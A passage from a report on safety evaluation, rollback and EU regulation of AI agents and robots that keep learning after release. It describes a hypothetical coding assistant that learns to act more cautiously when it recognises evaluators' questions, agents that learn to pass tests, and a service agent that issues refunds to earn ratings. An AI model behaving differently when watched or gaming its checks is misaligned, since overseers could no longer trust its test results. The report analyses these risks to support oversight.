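These limits work only if the learning part can't change or interfere with them. On the X-15-3, the adaptive system's oscillation interfered with the pilot's control when he needed it. For a language-model agent, the program that checks permissions should be kept where the agent can't edit it. The test for new rules also has to cover every place where the agent can store a lesson. Tayebati and colleagues assume that their agent won't save changes somewhere else to avoid the test, but OpenClaw agents saved what they had learned in at least six places without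 any apparent intention to avoid oversight.

### What rollback can't undo

Rolling back a change restores an agent's earlier behaviour but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If a bad rule leads an agent to pay 300 refunds and delete 40 customer records, removing the rule doesn't recover the money or the records. Restoring a robot's earlier software doesn't repair a shelf it has knocked over. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, people had already received its advice and may have acted on it.

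Operators can make some actions easier to undo. An agent could move files to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them, or schedule payments for the next day so a person has time to cancel them. Actions that can't be delayed or reversed, such as giving a patient a drug, need a check beforehand.

The operator also has to know which version to restore. If an agent updates every five hours and the operator notices a problem after ten days, any of 48 versions may have introduced it. The operator can find the first bad version in at most six tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This works only if the problem persists once it appears and the operator has a test that reliably detects it. If several updates caused the problem together, it may have no single source.

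To undo a change, every part of the agent that has changed needs to return to a compatible version. If the operator restores the model's weights but not its memory, the old model may read the bad lesson again. Restoring everything can cause a different problem. If the agent has moved a company's records to a new format since the last backup, the older version might not be able to read them, or might write new records in the old format.

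The old version may also be unfit for present conditions. Behdin and colleagues' frozen policies fell behind as their simulated hinge rusted, and restoring one would have brought back a controller that had never learned to overcome a stiff joint. Similarly, a delivery robot that returns to last year's gait may have more worn motors and a heavier load than that gait was tuned for. The gait's old test results don't account for changes to the robot or the warehouse since then.

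An operator can regularly test one or two saved versions on recent cases to check that at least one still works under current conditions. For a walking robot, the tests could include short supervised trials on the floor it currently walks on. If no saved version passes, it may be safer to stop the robot or limit it to a slow, simple gait while people repair the newer version. But stopping is not always an option for a machine that has to keep moving to stay safe, such as an aircraft.

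## How safety evaluation and law treat agents that change

Safety evaluators and regulators usually approve one version of a product. This works for a frozen agent, because people keep using the version that passed. An agent that keeps learning can differ from the approved version within days, so someone has to decide how much it may change before it needs another check.

### How an evaluation expires

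The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that a government safety institute usually receives a model, tests it and reports on what it can do, and the developer then releases that same model. The report stays accurate until the next version comes out. But if the model's weights change with use, the report describes only the model as it was when tested, and users get a series of later models that nobody has tested.

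The Initiative's example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months, and the test results could lapse in several ways:

- Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
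- Users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have a legitimate purpose, so it learns that an objection usually means the request is fine, and it refuses less often.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and behaves more cautiously with them than with ordinary users.

The last change is the hardest to deal with because testing the model again wouldn't reveal it.

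CodeBot is hypothetical, and the Initiative thinks continual learning on this scale is still fairly far off for the largest models. But in experiments, practice on harmless tasks has already led agents to comply with requests they used to refuse, and some commercial agents are updated often enough to cause a milder form of the problem. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, but it releases one about every five hours, so a two-week outside evaluation could finish about 67 versions behind.

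### What four proposed remedies would require

The Initiative suggests drift limits, update logs, continuous certification, and keeping the stable parts separate from the parts that learn. It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed.

With a drift limit, an agent could learn until it had moved a set distance from the version that passed, and would then need a new evaluation. Measuring the distance between the two sets of weights would be easy but misleading. In the MIT experiment described earlier, a tiny edit to a model's weights greatly raised its mathematics score. It would be better to compare behaviour:

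D = average over x of d(f₀(x), fₜ(x))

Here x is a test input, f₀ is the evaluated version, fₜ is the current one, and d is 0 if their responses are equivalent and 1 if they aren't. Because D is an average, a rare but serious change may barely affect it. If the agent's response changes on one input in 1,000, D is only 0.001, even if that input is a request for help with a weapon. Dangerous behaviours therefore need separate limits.

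An agent can also reach a limit quickly. Suppose an agent's refusal rate may fall by at most 2 percentage points, and each update lowers it by 0.1 points. If the agent updates every five hours, it would reach the limit in just over four days. Loosening the limit would save money on evaluations but allow more harm between them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly argues that when agents learn to score well on whatever their work rewards, how far they drift depends on how tightly their updates are bounded.

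Update logs would record what the agent learned from and when, so that investigators could trace a change in its behaviour. For an agent that learns by writing notes, the log could contain the notes. For one that changes its weights, a log of the training data would not show what the agent learned from it, so investigators would also need saved versions to test. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a full copy every five hours would take about 95 terabytes a year. Saving only a small adapter would take far less.

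Separating the stable parts from the learning parts would mean keeping safety behaviour in components that learning can't alter. Today's language models store safety training in the same weights as everything else, so developers would need a different architecture. Even that might not be enough, because Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it gained a memory, although its weights never changed. A frozen component protects people more reliably if it can block an action, as a permission check or a robot's backup controller can.

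Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring by regulators. Auditors would need ongoing access to the agent's weights, training data and update method, which companies may be reluctant to give. They would also have to define what they were certifying, since a model that changes with every conversation has no clear boundaries between versions. The Initiative suggests that evaluators state how long they expect their results to remain valid. For a learning agent, this period would probably be better measured in updates than in months, because a heavily used agent may change more in a week than a rarely used one does in a year.

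The Initiative also hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, will reduce the resources needed for monitoring. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check those features after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed network, and researchers have no mature way to follow such features as the network learns.

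### Tests that the agent learns from

More frequent testing creates another difficulty, because a learning agent may learn from the tests. If test questions arrive through the same channel as users' questions, the agent may store them in memory or train on the reactions to its answers. It could then get better at passing the tests without becoming safer.

Evaluators can prevent an agent from learning directly from a test by testing a copy with its learning switched off, then deleting the copy. The results can still influence the agent through its developers. If developers discard every version that fails and keep training the ones that pass, they may select for good test performance, as they would by reusing test cases for acceptance decisions. Evaluators would have to keep some tests private and replace them regularly.

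### Testing many possible histories

Even with a safe way to test, checking every change is impractical when each user's agent learns separately. Testing a million agents for ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours of computing every day. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose that evaluators study the paths an agent's behaviour could take as it learns. One of them, Fazl Barez, also wrote the Oxford post, so the two proposals aren't independent.

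They describe an agent's response y to an input x as a random draw that depends on the agent's internal state:

y ~ p(· | z, x)

The state z includes the agent's weights, memories and past conversations. In a frozen system z never changes, so a test of p still applies later, but every interaction with a learning system can change z, so the same question may later get a different answer.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the agent through long simulated histories. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to what the agent does, or let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would pause its learning and test both what it can do and what it tends to do. The tests must be broad, because learning can have odd side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" conversational style also made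 it mention goblins more often.

These histories would show how often ordinary use leads to harmful behaviour. They would also provide training data for a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts an agent's behaviour from its current state and likely next interactions. After release, the monitor could warn that a particular user's agent was likely to become harmful, in time for someone to intervene.

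The forecasts depend on similar agents with similar experiences staying similar. In a chaotic system they don't, because a small initial difference δ₀ grows exponentially:

δₜ = δ₀e^(λt)

λ is the growth rate. If the difference between two agents doubled every week, measuring their starting states a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten weeks.

The simulations could also miss a whole pattern of behaviour. An agent may settle into one of several stable patterns depending on what happens to it early on, and every simulated history might lead to a harmless one. For example, if no simulated customer had rewarded an unreasonable refund, evaluators might never have seen the customer-service agent described earlier start using refunds to earn good ratings. Evaluators therefore can't rule out a harmful pattern, however many harmless histories they simulate.

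Nobody knows how serious these obstacles are for real agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues present a research programme but no experiments, and they recommend starting with the memory features that chatbots already have. They also suggest designing agents that are easier to predict. One option is an update rule that brings slightly different agents closer together over time, as leakage does in adaptive controllers. Another is a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer predict the agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that developers would be free to ignore all of this unless governments required it.

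### Which changes need new approval in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act already has a rule for systems that learn after release. It places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work as medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider (normally the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, but an agent that learns in the field is partly developed after that point.

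Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if its current owner simply keeps using it (European Commission, *Article 43*). Such a modification can include a new software architecture or a new intended purpose (European Commission, *Recital 128*). Changes from learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 15 also requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning.

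Much therefore depends on what the provider wrote before release. An assessor could test a plan to retrain every month on the same kind of data, with a minimum accuracy for each group of people, but could not test a plan that said only "the system will improve with use". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that providers can choose how broad to make the original assessment, which affects how much reassessment others have to do later. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to, though the paper's author takes full responsibility for its content.

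The table applies the rule to some of its examples.

| Change | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| A job-screening system starts to assess existing staff for promotion, using new data and video analysis | Probably, unless the original assessment covered this |
| The same system retrains on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts between demographic groups | Unclear |
| The employer changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings | Unclear |
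| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |
| A hospital's risk model retrains on newer patients under a plan declared in advance | Probably not |

In the hospital example, other systems use the risk model's scores to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set the alarms that warn of a patient's decline after surgery. The update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But if it moves a patient from high risk to low risk, the alarm system will alert a nurse only after a larger change in the patient's vital signs. The alarm system may now work less well, even though nobody has changed it, because its developers tested it with the old scores. An assessor who looks at each system separately could miss this effect and approve the update.

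General-purpose agents fit the rule less well because they usually have no original assessment to compare with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, since it has given the chatbot a new purpose. But an office agent asked to help fill a vacancy might start ranking candidates by itself, even though nobody chose to deploy it for recruitment. CERRE considers the Act poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on modifications.

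None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the rules on modification and learning unchanged but delayed the requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. The regulation doesn't specify whether a system that has taught itself new behaviour still has the same design.

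### A warehouse robot learns a new floor

Suppose a legged warehouse robot is approved to work on concrete, and its owner opens a loading bay with a steel-grating floor. The robot slips on the grating. It records its crossings, trains a new gait module and updates its context recogniser to select that module on grating.

This robot would fall mainly under the EU's Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, the EU removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 43, which contains the exemption for planned learning, isn't on that list, so the manufacturer can't assume that the exemption will carry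 over.

The added requirements will cover AI that counts as high-risk, which depends partly on whether it is a safety component. Software that only improves performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. If a robot is heavy enough to injure someone when it falls, a new gait probably affects safety, even if the manufacturer describes it as a performance improvement.

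The AI Act's test is still useful for sorting the robot's changes. The table shows what a careful manufacturer could do under a plan that an assessor had approved in advance.

| Change | What to log | What to retest | New approval, by the AI Act's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adjusts its existing gait as it walks | Its estimates of the floor and its motor commands | Nothing, if the original tests covered these adjustments | No |
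| It adds a gait for grating | The recordings, the training method, the new module and its test results | Walking, stopping and turning on wet and dry grating, and switching to and from the old gaits | No, if the plan covers new gaits |
| It retrains the recogniser | The old and new versions, and which gait each selects | Every floor the robot uses, including concrete | No, but only if the plan covers the recogniser too |
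| The owner moves it to a shop open to the public | The new purpose and its risks | The whole robot | Probably yes |

A plan that allows new gaits because they leave the old ones unchanged could easily fail to cover the recogniser, which might select the wrong gait on concrete once new gaits are added.

A plan can cover floors that it doesn't name in advance. If the approved safety zone in front of the robot is 0.6 metres deep and the friction coefficient on wet grating is 0.25, the braking formula given earlier limits the robot to about 1.7 metres per second. The plan could allow any new gait that lets the robot stop within the zone in supervised trials, with the speed limit adjusted to the measured friction. An engineer at the manufacturer could then approve the gait for wet grating without a new outside assessment, if the law accepted such plans. If the robot failed the trials, it would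 have to stay out of the loading bay.

### Who answers for an injury?

Suppose the robot later slips on the grating and injures a worker. The logs could help investigators determine whether the cause was the new gait, the wrong choice of gait or something unrelated, such as a worn foot. Without the logs, as the Initiative warns, investigators may be unable to separate the effects of the original training from the effects of what the robot learned in use.

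Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its new provider and take over the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then share technical documents and known failure modes with the new provider and give it access for testing. By this logic, the manufacturer would remain responsible for a gait that the robot learned under the manufacturer's plan. The warehouse owner would become responsible if the owner used its own software to train the gait outside the plan. Responsibility is less clear if the robot learned something outside the plan by itself, since neither company decided to make the change.

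These duties determine who has to get the robot assessed and who can be fined. Liability law governs compensation for the worker. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer writing in the Indian newspaper Mint, proposes dividing liability for models that keep learning between developers and deployers. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continued training, but their liability would then end, as an electricity company's does at the customer's meter. Whoever deployed the model would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken.

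The proposal gives the warehouse owner, who chooses the floors and the work, a strong reason to be careful. One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that a householder can hire an electrician to inspect the wiring beyond the meter, whereas the warehouse owner can't read the robot's weights. The manufacturer designed the process that changes those weights, and would have less reason to make it safe if its liability ended at delivery. A court or legislature could divide responsibility by what each side controlled, making the manufacturer responsible for how the robot learns and the owner for where it works.

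### Slow repairs and unnoticed drift

One complaint about approval rules is that they delay useful repairs. If the robot's engineers can fix the slipping in a day but a new assessment takes three months, the owner has to keep using a robot with a known fault or go without it until the assessment is finished. A plan approved in advance avoids this delay only for problems that someone foresaw, but owners want robots that learn partly because owners can't foresee every problem. The exemption for older designs could also discourage safety improvements. If an improvement requires a significant redesign, an exempt system would become subject to the full requirements, so a company might keep the older, less safe design.

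Regulators could let operators make some changes immediately, such as lowering a robot's top speed, and review them afterwards. This would work for many repairs. But even a restriction can be dangerous if it makes the robot stop in front of a forklift.

The opposite complaint is that the rules miss gradual drift. A new assessment is required only when a change counts as substantial, and hundreds of small updates might each fall within the plan. The job-screening system could become slightly less accurate for older applicants every month without a noticeable drop in any one month. A plan that limited only the size of each update would allow this. To prevent it, as with bio-creep, the plan would also need to limit the total change since the last full assessment.

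Monitoring after sale is supposed to catch what the assessment misses. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore fit monitoring to their own systems, but they have more freedom to leave out a measure that would reveal drift.

Both complaints can apply to the same robot. The rules might delay its new gait for grating by months because nobody had planned for that surface, while permitting a series of updates that each made its gait on concrete slightly worse. Limits on measured results would help with both problems, because a repair that stayed within them could go ahead quickly and accumulated drift beyond them would trigger a new assessment. Such limits are practical for a robot's stopping distance but much harder to set for an office agent,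 because nobody has an equally reliable measure of its honesty or judgement.
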